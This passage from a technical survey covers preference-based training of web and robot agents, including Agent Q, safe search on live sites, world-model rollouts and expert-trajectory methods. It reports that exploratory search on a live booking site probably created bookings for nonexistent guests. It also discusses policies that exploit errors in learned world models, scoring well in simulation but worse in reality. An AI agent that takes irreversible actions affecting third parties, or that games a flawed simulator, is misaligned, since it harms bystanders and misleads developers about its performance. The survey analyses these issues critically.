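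Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2. Two actions have failed in every rollout, so their search values are both 0, and the critic's estimates for them are 1 and 0.5. The combined values, 0.5 and 0.25, differ by more than the threshold, so the method stores a pair whose label comes entirely from the critic. Outcomes alone would have provided no pair. The critic's estimates can also reverse the ranking from outcomes. If two actions have search values of 0.75 and 0.25 and the critic's estimates are 0 and 1, the combined values are 0.375 and 0.625, so the action that succeeded three times as often becomes the rejected one.

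Putta and colleagues support this use of DPO with a theorem, which they adapt from earlier work on mathematical reasoning. Its condition is that preferences follow the true action values: when the data compares actions $a$ and $b$, it marks $a$ as preferred with probability $\sigma(Q(h,a) - Q(h,b))$. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{Q(h,a)/\beta}$$

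This is the formula from DPO's derivation with the action value in place of the reward. The same policy is also optimal when the objective in that derivation covers the whole task. A developer can therefore train on stored comparisons of single steps and, if the condition holds, reach the best policy for the whole task. With $\beta = 0.1$, if an action's value is 0.5 higher than its sibling's, the formula multiplies the ratio of its probability to the sibling's by about 148.

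Agent Q meets the condition only roughly. The theorem requires the values of the optimal policy, but Agent Q estimates them from a limited number of rollouts by an imperfect policy and from the critic's ranking. Its labels are also more one-sided than the theorem requires. Under the theorem, an action with a value of 0.75 should be preferred to one with a value of 0.25 in 62% of comparisons, and even certain success should be preferred to certain failure in only 73%. Agent Q always marks the higher value as preferred, so the loss on such a pair keeps falling as long as training pushes the two actions' probabilities apart. How far the policy moves therefore depends on the length of training as well as on $\beta$ and the values.

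### Results in the simulated shop

WebShop contains 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,087 written requests. *WebShop* (2022), the paper that introduced it, gives the example of a request for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. When the agent buys something, a program scores the purchase by the share of the requirements it meets, and lowers the score if the product is the wrong type. A waterproof, soft-soled sneaker at the right price but in the wrong colour would score 0.75. The success rate counts only perfect scores.

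Putta and colleagues started with xLAM-v0.1-r, a model already trained on WebShop demonstrations. It completed 28.6% of the 1,087 test requests. SFT on successful attempts raised this to 31.3%. DPO on whole trajectories, with successful attempts preferred over failed ones, raised it to 40.6% according to the paper's text or 37.5% according to a figure caption. The text also reports a 9.3-point gain over SFT, which matches the 40.6% figure.

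The sibling pairs from the search added 0.9 points to the DPO result. Putta and colleagues suggest that WebShop tasks are short enough, at 6.8 steps on average, for a model to learn which steps mattered from whole attempts.

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, found a larger benefit from sibling pairs in the same shop. They used MCTS to collect the pairs, but trained a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model on them to rank the agent's proposed actions. With five proposals per step, a small agent averaged a reward of 0.61 with a ranker trained on sibling pairs and 0.50 with one trained on whole trajectories. Without a ranker, it averaged 0.30. Sibling pairs can therefore be useful even when tasks are short, although a ranker only has to recognize a good action, while Agent Q's policy also has to propose it.

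Search helped Agent Q more at run time than in training. The starting model's success rate rose from 28.6% to 48.4% when it ran MCTS during the test, with no further training. The trained model with search reached 50.5%, slightly above the 50.0% average for 13 paid online workers, though the best seven workers reached 59.6%. The comparison also favours the agent if its run-time search used purchase scores, as the training search did, because people would also do better if they could buy an item, learn its score and try again.

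### The agent that never turned the page

WebShop spreads its search results over several pages. After DPO on whole trajectories, the agent almost always chose the best match on the first page and ignored the "next" button. Putta and colleagues saw this as a main reason it performed worse than people, and they introduced MCTS to make the agent explore more.

This is a coverage problem, because no preference pair can favour opening the second page if the agent never opens it. Among attempts that stay on the first page, the agent succeeds when it chooses well there, so DPO strengthens its habit of staying on that page.

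Two years earlier, *WebShop* had reported something similar with much smaller models. Reinforcement learning after imitation cut the average attempt from 9.4 steps to 4.8, compared with 11.3 for human experts, and the agent looked at fewer products and tried fewer queries. Its average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4, but it chose the right size or colour less often, and its success rate fell slightly, from 29.1% to 28.7%. In another test, a program with access to the hidden scores searched using the customer's own words, checked every result, and bought the best one. It succeeded 85.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% for buying the first result. The search results therefore usually included a suitable product, but an agent without those scores would still have to recognize it.

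### Results on a live booking site

On OpenTable, the agent had to find a restaurant, set the date, time and party size, choose any seating options, enter the customer's details and complete the reservation. This took 13.9 steps on average, about twice as many as a WebShop task. The xLAM model completed none of the bookings, so Putta and colleagues switched to Llama 3 70B Instruct, an open model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of bookings each version completed. All the DPO versions started from the same SFT model.

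| Training | Without search | With search at run time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | – |
| SFT on 600 successful trajectories | 67.2 | 84.3 |
| SFT, then DPO on whole trajectories | 71.8 | – |
| SFT, then DPO on sibling pairs, search values only | 75.2 | – |
| SFT, then DPO on sibling pairs, search and critic values | 81.7 | 95.4 |

Training raised the success rate by 63.1 points, with 48.6 from imitation and 14.5 from the preference stage. The model apparently needed to learn how to operate the site before it could benefit from finer comparisons. But the preference stage removed 44% of the failures that remained after imitation, so it contributed more than its smaller point gain implies.

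DPO on whole trajectories would have gained 4.6 of the 14.5 points. Comparing siblings by their outcomes gained another 3.4, and adding the critic gained 6.5 more. The critic therefore helped more than the branching, even though it was no more capable than the policy. Some of its benefit may have come from better exploration, because it also guides the search. The gains were larger than in WebShop, which Putta and colleagues attribute to the longer tasks, where the outcome alone reveals less about each step.

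The SFT model with search at run time scored 84.3%, compared with 81.7% for the fully trained model without search. Training had captured much, but not all, of what search could find. The fully trained model with search scored 95.4%, while GPT-4o, which had no training on the site and no search, scored 62.6%.

### Why live sites are harder

An agent that learns through search has to try actions that may turn out badly. In a simulator this uses only computing time, but on a live site it can affect other people. If all 600 successful trajectories came from the starting model, which succeeded 18.6% of the time, collecting them took about 3,200 attempts. Each success required clicking the button that completes the reservation, so unless something blocked the final request, a restaurant would have held a table for a guest who didn't exist.

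Putta and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a way to undo actions, which real sites don't always offer. They warn that mistakes during the search may be hard to reverse, especially with emails, payments and official filings. They conclude that this limits where developers can safely use Agent Q, and suggest additional safety critics and human involvement in training.

Irreversible actions can also make the labels wrong, because sibling branches may no longer start from the same state. If one branch books the last table for seven o'clock, a sibling that tries later will fail even if its first action was just as good. The method may then store a preference that reflects only the order of the attempts. Other customers can cause the same error by booking tables during the search.

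A live site's records are also private, so a developer can't write a program to check whether a booking is correct. Instead, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that takes images, judged each attempt from its final screenshot and a condensed history. It checked the date and time, the party size, the customer's details and the click that completed the reservation. Putta and colleagues also tried Llama 3 70B as the judge, but human checks showed that a model able to see the page was more accurate. Any mistake by GPT-4V would affect which trajectories were chosen for SFT, the search values, and probably the reported success rates.

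Few systems can reverse such effects even now. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and other state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had one that could reverse an external effect, such as a payment.

### Going back without undoing

Researchers have since looked for ways to search a site without restoring it. In *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) let the agent decide when to go back and to which earlier page. The browser then reloads that page's saved address. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, this raised the success rate with Llama 3.3 70B to 44.3%, from 38.1% for an agent that only moved forward. A search that always switched to the highest-scoring page reached 39.8%. With Qwen2.5-72B the gain was about two points, less than the variation between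 runs. Reloading a page doesn't undo changes to the site's records, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some changes can't be reversed.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree search that distinguishes safe actions, which change only temporary things such as the scroll position or an open menu, from destructive ones, which change stored data. Before acting, the program flags most button clicks and presses of Enter as possibly destructive, unless the button's label suggests something harmless like "search". The search tries safe actions early and postpones the flagged ones. After an action, the program checks the browser's request and counts the action as safe if the request only retrieves data, or destructive if it submits, changes or deletes data. If the action was destructive, the search discards every earlier state and starts a new tree from the current page.

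To return to an earlier page after safe actions, the search opens a second browser tab, loads the nearest page it can reach by URL, and repeats the remaining steps there. At each step it compares the page with a saved copy and gives up if they differ. The original tab stays unchanged unless the whole replay succeeds.

These precautions helped on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a software development platform. In a test on 155 tasks with GPT-4o, adding ordinary tree search lowered the success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%, a loss of five tasks. The full system reached 60.0%. Most of the improvement came with the rule for choosing the next action to try based on safety and reversibility as well as expected reward. Handling destructive actions and saving return points had no effect on the overall rate by themselves.

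However, only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance turned out to be destructive. The check afterwards is more reliable, but it only detects changes that have already happened. It keeps the search from relying on outdated pages but doesn't prevent the agent from deleting someone's data.

Dihan and colleagues used their search to complete tasks. Using it to collect preference pairs would leave a gap in the data, because once the agent has submitted a form, it can't go back to see what would have happened if it had cancelled. The pairs would mostly compare ways of browsing and would rarely cover choices where a mistake has lasting effects.

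Another option is to block the request that would make an action irreversible. *ClawBench* (2026) tests agents on live websites, and for each task a person identifies the final request that would have an irreversible effect, which the test program stops before it reaches the site. A developer could compare siblings the same way, by checking what each branch was about to submit. However, someone must examine every task beforehand, and the benchmark excludes tasks where stopping one request isn't enough. For more general warnings, developers could use *WebGuard* (2025), in which trained annotators graded actions on real websites by risk, separating minor, reversible effects on the user from serious or irreversible ones.

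### Replacing the live site

Developers can avoid the problem by training on a copy of the website. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, March 2026) describes VeriEnv, a system in which a coding agent running GPT-5.2 rebuilds a website from screenshots, including its database, and writes a program to check each task. Chae, Park and Ritter made 149 copies, which on average took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 each, and trained agents by SFT on successful attempts from 97 of them. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, Qwen3-4B improved from 7.9% to 13.9%. These agents did not learn from preference pairs, but a search could use copies like these to compare siblings without affecting anyone.

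The copies also have faults. Human testers found that the search function worked on 81% of the copies they examined and filters on 88%. They judged the success check correct in only 76% of cases. The most common cause of errors in the check was a reset that filled the database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched the site and a correct action can be marked as a failure.

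More recent systems restore the data exactly. *WebHarbor* (2026) requires the coding agent that builds a copy of a site to verify that a reset returns the database to its original state, byte for byte. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), which builds on those copies, loads a fresh database from a read-only snapshot before every attempt. To compare siblings in the middle of a task, a search would also have to save the database at that point or repeat the earlier steps from the beginning. *Fara-1.5* (2026) collects ordinary browsing data from live sites and uses six replicas for tasks behind a login, such as sending an email or booking a flight.

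A learned world model can replace the website. In *WebSynthesis*, Gao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the page that follows each action, then ran MCTS on its predictions, with GPT-4 scoring the steps. They used the results for SFT rather than DPO. They turned failed siblings into recovery examples, in which the agent takes a wrong step, goes back and takes the right one. Training on successful paths alone gave 6.0% on WebArena-Lite, and adding the recovery examples raised this to 9.7%.

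Preliminary training in reading web pages brought the agent to 14.9%. An agent trained on 7,400 real trajectories reached 11.2% without this preliminary training and 14.9% with it. Gao and colleagues' roughly 4,000 predicted trajectories were thus about as useful as the real ones. But errors accumulate when a model predicts several pages in a row. The search also reuses its first prediction for any address it revisits, which keeps the pages consistent but could hide a real change, such as an item the agent has added to its basket.

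Existing records also contain some branches. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) merged pages that appeared in more than one recorded attempt. If one attempt had clicked a link on a page and another had typed a query there, the merged page showed the results of both actions. This produced 7,730 such decision points from 2,839 trajectories without returning to any site. The paper then trained a world model to describe what is distinctive about each action's result, and GPT-4o used the world model's predictions to choose among five proposed actions. Success on WebArena-Lite was 28.5%, compared with 21.8% when GPT-4o ranked five proposals without predictions and 13.9% when it proposed only one action.

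The merged records show what each action led to but not which action was better, so a developer would still need outcomes or a judge to turn them into preference pairs. The method also matches pages by their visible content, so it can treat two pages as the same even when the items in the basket or the account settings differ. A later difference in outcome may then come from the basket or settings rather than from the action.

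## Robots that rewind inside a learned simulator

Tree search requires trying two actions from an identical situation, which a physical robot can't do. If it knocks over a tower of blocks, someone has to rebuild the tower, and the blocks never sit in quite the same way again.

A robot's actions can be rewound inside a world model, which is usually a video generator that predicts the next camera images from recent images and a planned movement. The model's state is data in memory, so a program can save it, restore it and try a different movement. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to run Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) for a two-armed robot.

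A hand-built simulator, like the ones for household planners, can also restore a state, but every new scene takes work to build and looks different from a real camera image. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy in a learned world model and in a hand-built simulator, without rewinding in either. On the real robot, training in the world model gave better results on three of four tasks, including opening a drawer, with 58% success compared with 34%. Training in the hand-built simulator gave better results for closing the drawer, with 74% compared with 62%. The two versions used different rewards, which may explain part of the difference.

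### Branching from a recorded attempt

The policy in Rollback is π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. It plans in chunks, each about 1.7 seconds of movement in two of the three tasks. The world model, GE-Sim 2.0, predicts what the robot's three cameras would show after a chunk and where its arm joints would be. The search works as follows:

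1. The program picks a recorded attempt, either a demonstration or one of the robot's own successes or failures. The moments between chunks become the first nodes of the tree, and the real outcome counts as its first result.
2. MCTS selects a node. The program restores the world model to that moment, and the policy samples a new chunk. If nobody has branched from the node before, the policy samples two.
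3. The policy and the world model continue from there until the task succeeds or the rollout reaches a depth limit, which is 12 chunks for the longest task.
4. A reward model, trained for each task on labelled robot videos, judges whether the rollout succeeded. The search backs up a score of 1 or 0.
5. Where siblings have clearly different results, the search runs more rollouts from the least-tested one. It aims for at least five per sibling, or nine in the ball-tossing task.
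6. The search ends once it has simulated 256 chunks.

Robot movements are continuous, so there is always another one to try. If the search added a new action at every visit, it would never learn much about any of them. Progressive widening prevents this by limiting a node with $N$ visits to

$$\left\lceil c \cdot \max(1, N)^{\alpha} \right\rceil$$

actions. With the settings for block extraction, $c = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a node can have two actions after one visit, three after four and five after nine. Luo and colleagues also add actions beyond the first pair only where the siblings' results already differ. This saves computation, but if both proposals at a node keep failing, the search never tries a third one there and may miss a good move.

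The siblings share the same saved images and joint positions, but these don't capture the full physical state, such as how tightly a block sits in the tower. The comparison between siblings is therefore exact inside the world model but only approximate for the real robot.

### Labels relative to the best sibling

Luo and colleagues divide each action's value by the highest value among the siblings to get a ratio $\rho$ between 0 and 1, then sort the actions into five bins:

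$$b = \min(5,\; 1 + \lfloor 5\rho \rfloor)$$

If three siblings have values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, their ratios are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which puts them in bins 5, 3 and 2. If all the siblings share one bin, the program discards the group because it contains no preference. It also discards groups in which every rollout failed.

The bins also set a minimum gap. Values of 0.9 and 0.8 both fall in bin 5, so the program treats them as a tie. But the gap is relative, so values of 0.1 and 0.05 fall in bins 5 and 3. A difference that small could easily be noise. The best sibling always gets the top label, even if it succeeded in only one rollout out of ten.

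Luo and colleagues write the bin number into the policy's prompt and train the policy to reproduce each action under its own label, whereas DPO would turn each group into pairs. On the robot, the prompt always specifies bin 5. Half of the training examples omit the label, so the policy also learns to act without one. At run time, the program predicts movements with and without the label and amplifies the difference by a factor of 1.5.

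DPO uses the probabilities of actions, which π0.5 doesn't readily give because it produces a movement by gradually refining random noise. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025) got around this in *NORA-1.5* by substituting the model's prediction errors for the probabilities. They sampled several actions, used a world model to predict how close each would bring the robot to its goal, and trained on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring actions. The world model's scores were noisy, so they added a second score for closeness to the demonstrated action. This makes the labels steadier but penalizes good actions that differ from the demonstration.

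Rollback's policy also trains on demonstrations and real attempts. Every action in a successful attempt gets bin 5 and every action in a failed one gets bin 1, so this part of the data still has the credit assignment problem that the tree avoids.

### Blocks, balls and curling stones

Luo and colleagues tested three tasks on a real robot. In block extraction, the robot pulls a block out of a Jenga tower without collapsing it. In ball tossing, it throws a ball into a bucket. In tabletop curling, the robot and a person each slide two stones toward a target, and the closer stones score.

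Luo and colleagues compared Rollback with three other ways of training π0.5. SFT used only demonstrations. RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, also learns from real attempts, and a separate model estimates how good each action was. RISE learns from rollouts in a world model but never rewinds, and they rebuilt it on GE-Sim 2.0. The table gives success rates in percent. The frozen version of Rollback used a world model that stopped learning before the search began.

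| Training | Block extraction (150 trials) | Ball tossing (90) | Curling (135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.67 | 23.33 | 48.89 |
| RECAP | 56.00 | 25.56 | 51.11 |
| RISE | 58.67 | 28.89 | 52.59 |
| Rollback, frozen world model | 64.67 | 26.67 | 52.59 |
| Rollback | 69.33 | 40.00 | 64.44 |

Rollback beat RISE, the strongest baseline, by 10.67, 11.11 and 11.85 points. With this many trials, each gain is 1.6 to 2 times its standard error. Any one gain could therefore be partly luck, but three such gains together are unlikely to be. The improvement was uneven. In curling, success rose from 0% with SFT to 80% for one starting position but fell from 60% to 20% for another.

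Training took about eight hours with one robot and 48 H200 GPUs, 40 of which ran the search. This doesn't include the earlier training of the policy and the world model on data for each task.

Rollback also did better than people who performed two of the tasks by hand. They succeeded in 31.48% of ball tosses and 58.39% of curling games, though these averages come from only three people. The robot passed them after six and four hours of training, respectively. The demonstrations were recorded by people controlling the robot remotely, which lowered their success rates to 16.53% and 38.94%, so the policy ended up far better than the people it learned from.

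Averaging over several rollouts helped a lot. When Luo and colleagues labelled each action in block extraction from a single rollout, the success rate fell to 59.33%, almost the same as with RISE.

### Actions that succeed only in the model

A world model adds a source of label noise that a real environment doesn't have. If the model wrongly predicts that a tower stays upright after a rough push, the search records the push as a success. More rollouts don't remove this kind of systematic error.

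Search can make the problem worse by selecting for these mistakes. Suppose the world model turns 5% of failing pushes into successes. When both of the policy's proposals would really fail, exactly one of them will appear to succeed 9.5% of the time. The program would have discarded the group without the error, but instead it puts the false success in bin 5 and trains the policy to repeat it.

As the policy changes, it also reaches situations that are rare in the world model's training data, where predictions are least reliable. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this in tests that used an ordinary robot simulator in place of the real world. As the policy trained inside a fixed world model, its success there kept rising, but its success in the simulator lagged behind.

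*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a world model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, such a pair always exists unless the model's ranking of policies exactly matches their real ranking or the model rates them all the same. This holds even among policies close to the best one.

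Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without a large one. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, for any situation and action, between the model's probabilities for what happens next and the real ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest reversal the developer will tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The safe horizon is

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

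With $\varepsilon = 1$, an error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.04 allows only 6. The theorem covers worlds with finitely many situations and actions. It guarantees that a reversal exists but does not show how often training would find it.

### Correcting the model with real attempts

Rollback limits these errors by continuing to train the world model during the eight hours. The robot keeps attempting the task with the latest policy, and each attempt records what actually happened after each movement. The new data therefore covers the situations the policy now reaches, which are the ones the search is about to use.

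With a frozen world model, Rollback achieved only one more successful toss in 90 trials and two more successful curling games in 135 than the RECAP policy it started from. It did no better than RISE on these tasks, so rewinding helped little there unless the world model kept learning. But in block extraction, the frozen version still achieved 8.67 points of the full system's 13.33-point gain over RECAP. Luo and colleagues don't explain this difference. They also don't specify whether RISE's copy of the world model kept learning, which would affect how much of Rollback's advantage comes from the search itself.

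To measure the world model's accuracy, the researchers replayed the recorded movements of 64 curling attempts and compared the predicted images with the real ones. The average error in pixel brightness was 19.52 for the frozen model and 12.96 for the updated one. In one replay, a stone had stopped at the centre of the target, but the frozen model showed it moving to the edge, which would change the score. But the updated model had trained on the same 64 attempts, so the test probably overstates how well it would predict new ones.

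In block extraction, they replayed eight failed attempts five times each, and the reward model never labeled a replay a success. This is reassuring, but eight attempts are too few to rule out occasional false successes, and the test didn't include movements that a search had picked because they looked successful.

The source of the real data matters as well as the amount. Jiang and colleagues trained a world model on 1,500 attempts by the original policy, which led to an average success rate of 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the same policy raised this to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that demonstrations are mostly successes, so a world model trained on them has few failures to learn from and its predictions are too optimistic. They retrained theirs on the robot's own attempts, including failures.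 Success rose by 39.2 points over the original policy, and they attribute 11.6 points to the attempts generated in the world model.

Other systems limit how much a wrong prediction can affect training. Errors grow as a rollout gets longer, so Jiang and colleagues start some rollouts from recorded moments just before the policy tends to fail. Without this, the 82.5% fell to 79.7%. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to the four-stage task of packaging a phone by starting short rollouts at the beginning of each stage, and success rose from 30% to 75%. Rollback gets some of the same benefit by branching from real attempts.

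*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to estimate how unreliable each predicted chunk is, and reduces the reward accordingly. Average success on two real tasks rose from 67.5% to 80.0%, with 20 trials per task. The best size of the reduction differed between tasks. The policy loses useful experience if the reduction is too large, and false successes still count if it is too small.

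### Repairing the model with preferences

Collecting more real attempts is sometimes too expensive or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, July 2026) proposes that people could correct the world model by comparing its predictions. Most people can't demonstrate a difficult robot task, but they can see that an object shouldn't pass through a wall.

People judging the simulator's predictions must be asked which is more realistic, not which is more successful. Suppose a world model predicts two routes through a maze, one that takes seven steps and one that reaches the goal in three by cutting through a wall. If asked which route is better, people might choose the shorter one and so reinforce the error, but they would reject it if asked which is more realistic.

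The method uses the Bradley-Terry model, as DPO does, but it trains the world model instead of the policy. It compares the log-probabilities that the world model assigns to the two predictions instead of comparing rewards. Training on the labels therefore makes realistic predictions more likely. RENEW trains three copies of the world model and concentrates its questions on situations where they disagree, so it can't find mistakes that all three share.

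The experiments used simple puzzles and control problems, and a program with access to the true rules supplied the labels in place of people. To train a model from scratch, RENEW needed about a million labels to match training on 1,000 real transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 labels raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were about random situations. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the world model, while questions about random situations made it worse.

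Results were mixed when positions could vary continuously, as they do for a robot. With pairwise comparisons, random questions worked better than RENEW on both problems tested. In such settings, two predictions from the same model are often nearly identical, so comparing them provides little information.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the accuracy of the repaired models and the disagreement between copies, but they didn't train a policy inside the models, so they didn't test whether the repairs stop a policy from exploiting the errors. The repairs also address only obvious violations of physics. A person could probably spot a curling stone that moves after it has stopped, but not one that stops a few centimetres short of where it should, even though an error that small can decide which stone scores.

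## Expert trajectories and stronger teachers as the source of preferences

A developer who has successful trajectories, or access to a more capable model, can get preferences with much less exploration than a tree search requires. Each preference pair uses the expert's action as the preferred one and the agent's own mistake as the rejected one.

### How small errors compound

An agent that imitates an expert learns only from situations the expert reached. Suppose a household agent picks up a bowl instead of a pan. The expert never made this mistake, so the demonstrations don't show how to put the bowl back. The agent is now in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another mistake, a problem researchers call compounding error.

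Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of these errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost over a task of $T$ steps, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's. The theorem assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visits. The learner has $T$ chances to leave the expert's path, and leaving it can raise the cost of up to $T$ steps, which gives the factor $T^2$.

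With an error rate of 1%, the extra cost of a 10-step task is at most 1 out of a possible 10. The limit rises to 25 out of 50 for 50 steps and 100 out of 100 for 100 steps, where it equals the maximum and so guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, but Ross and colleagues note that the cost does grow this fast in some problems.

Many language-model agents get one score at the end of a task instead of a penalty at every step. For these agents, similar reasoning limits the drop in success rate to $T\varepsilon$, because an agent that never leaves the expert's path does as well as the expert. Even so, an error rate of 1% could lower the success rate by up to 20 percentage points in a 20-step task.

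Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner attempts the task, and the expert gives the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached. The learner then retrains on all the answers collected so far. The gap between the learner's performance and the expert's then grows only in proportion to the task's length, provided the expert could recover from any single mistake with a limited loss in performance. However, the expert must be available throughout training, so a file of old demonstrations isn't enough.

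### Turning the agent's failures into rejected examples

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, found a way to learn from an agent's mistakes without asking the expert anything new. Their method from March 2024, exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), works as follows:

1. The agent learns to imitate expert trajectories through SFT.
2. It attempts each training task once, and the environment scores the result.
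3. A program compares this score with the score of the expert's trajectory for the same task. The trajectory with the higher score becomes the preferred one and the other becomes the rejected one. If the scores are equal, the program discards the pair.
4. The agent trains on the pairs with DPO, and can then repeat the process from step 2.

For WebShop, Song and colleagues used expert trajectories recorded by people and others generated by GPT-4, keeping only the GPT-4 trajectories that scored above 0.7. For ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the trajectories came from an included program that finds solutions. The ALFWorld trajectories came with the benchmark. Some of the WebShop demonstrations are imperfect, so the agent sometimes does better than the expert, and its attempt then becomes the preferred one.

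The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100. All the results are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, except those for GPT-4, which had only a prompt with one worked example. "Own successes" means SFT on the expert trajectories plus the agent's successful attempts.

| Test | GPT-4 | SFT | SFT with own successes | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.2 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
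| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 64.8 | 67.4 | 71.6 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new variations | 64.4 | 53.0 | 54.3 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 42.9 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 38.1 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 72.4 |

ETO beat SFT by 4 to 12 points. The agent's successes alone accounted for little of this gain, except on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. Song and colleagues emphasize the 12-point gain in reward on new variations of ScienceWorld tasks, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water, but this reward includes partial credit. The share of tasks completed rose by only 5 points on new variations, from 73.5% to 78.2%, and by 10 points on familiar tasks. ETO therefore helped with unfamiliar tasks, but the evidence that it helps most there is weak.

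Repeating the process soon stopped helping. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, performance rose for two rounds and declined after the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and later rounds left the agent worse than it was after SFT. Song and colleagues suspect that the agent overfits to the tasks and expert trajectories, which stay the same in every round.

They also tried training without expert trajectories in WebShop. They sampled attempts from the untrained model, which averaged 17.9, and paired attempts that had different scores. DPO on these pairs reduced the model's average to 12.5. SFT on its own successes raised the average to 48.4, and adding DPO after that raised it to 51.2. The comparisons with failures therefore helped only after the model had learned from its successes. Without demonstrations, the agent still improved substantially, but it scored 16 points below the version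 trained with them.

### Testing each expert step with rollouts

ETO treats every action in a failed attempt as equally bad. Song and colleagues also tried comparing single actions. The agent followed the expert's trajectory up to some step and then continued on its own, and they used the final score to judge whether its next action was better or worse than the expert's. With the same training settings as before, the WebShop reward fell to 8.3. Gentler settings raised it to 62.8, slightly below SFT. They suggest that the final score was too inaccurate a measure of a single action.

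Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) describe a version of this method that uses more rollouts in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*. They also start the agent from points along the expert's trajectory. To value the expert's action and the agent's action, a frozen copy of the SFT agent completes the task five times after each, and the average score becomes that action's value. The program stores a pair only if the agent's action has a clearly lower value than the expert's and its attempt also ends with a lower score. The preferred example is the rest of the expert's trajectory, and the rejected one is the rest of the agent's attempt.

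This method, known as IPR, is a limited form of search that branches only from the expert's path. It also tests whether the agent's choice was worse instead of assuming it was. If the agent finds another good way to continue, its action will usually get a similar value, so the program won't reject it.

With Llama-2-7B, IPR reached an average reward of 71.3 on WebShop, compared with 67.4 for ETO, and 74.7 in ALFWorld's new rooms, compared with 72.4. These ETO scores are identical to those in *Trial and Error*, although the two papers list training sets of different sizes, so the comparison may not come from a single experiment. The test with Llama-3-8B is cleaner because that model came out after ETO. On WebShop, it scored 61.2 with SFT, 66.2 with ETO and 72.0 with IPR.

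Xiong and colleagues train on whole-trajectory pairs, step-level pairs and expert imitation together. Removing the step-level pairs lowered the Llama-2-7B agent's WebShop score from 71.3 to 66.4, and removing the imitation term lowered it to 61.8. On a database task, removing the imitation term lowered the score from 61.3 to 31.7, below the 54.9 from SFT alone. The imitation term directly raises the probability of the successful trajectory, which DPO alone can lower.

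The rollouts slowed training. On WebShop, SFT took 1 hour, ETO 2.5 hours and three rounds of IPR 5.3 hours. Xiong and colleagues also trained a model to predict the action values so that later agents could skip the rollouts. Llama-3-8B scored 70.6 with this model, compared with 72.0 with real rollouts and 66.2 with ETO.

### Preferences without running the environment

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) removes the rollouts. At each step of an expert trajectory, the model in training proposes four actions. A program discards any that it can't parse and any that amount to the same decision as the expert's, such as the same tool call with its arguments in a different order. The remaining action to which the model assigns the highest probability becomes the rejected action, and the expert's becomes the preferred one. The environment never carries out the rejected action. The program collects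 new rejected actions from the updated model in each of five rounds.

The method also keeps an imitation term during DPO. It presents each decision in several formats, for example with different tool names, so that the model learns the decision rather than its wording. In some versions, the history contains an artificial mistake and its error message just before the expert's step. This gives the model a little practice at continuing after an error, which ordinary demonstrations rarely offer.

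One of the tests was the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent uses an online shop's software tools to help a simulated customer. Chen and Yuille compared the method with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the agent makes several attempts at the same task, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The table gives success rates in percent for three sizes of Qwen3.5, averaged over three training runs.

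| Model size | SFT | SFT with varied formats | ETO | GRPO | Agentic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 18.0 | 22.1 | 28.5 | 32.1 | 35.2 |
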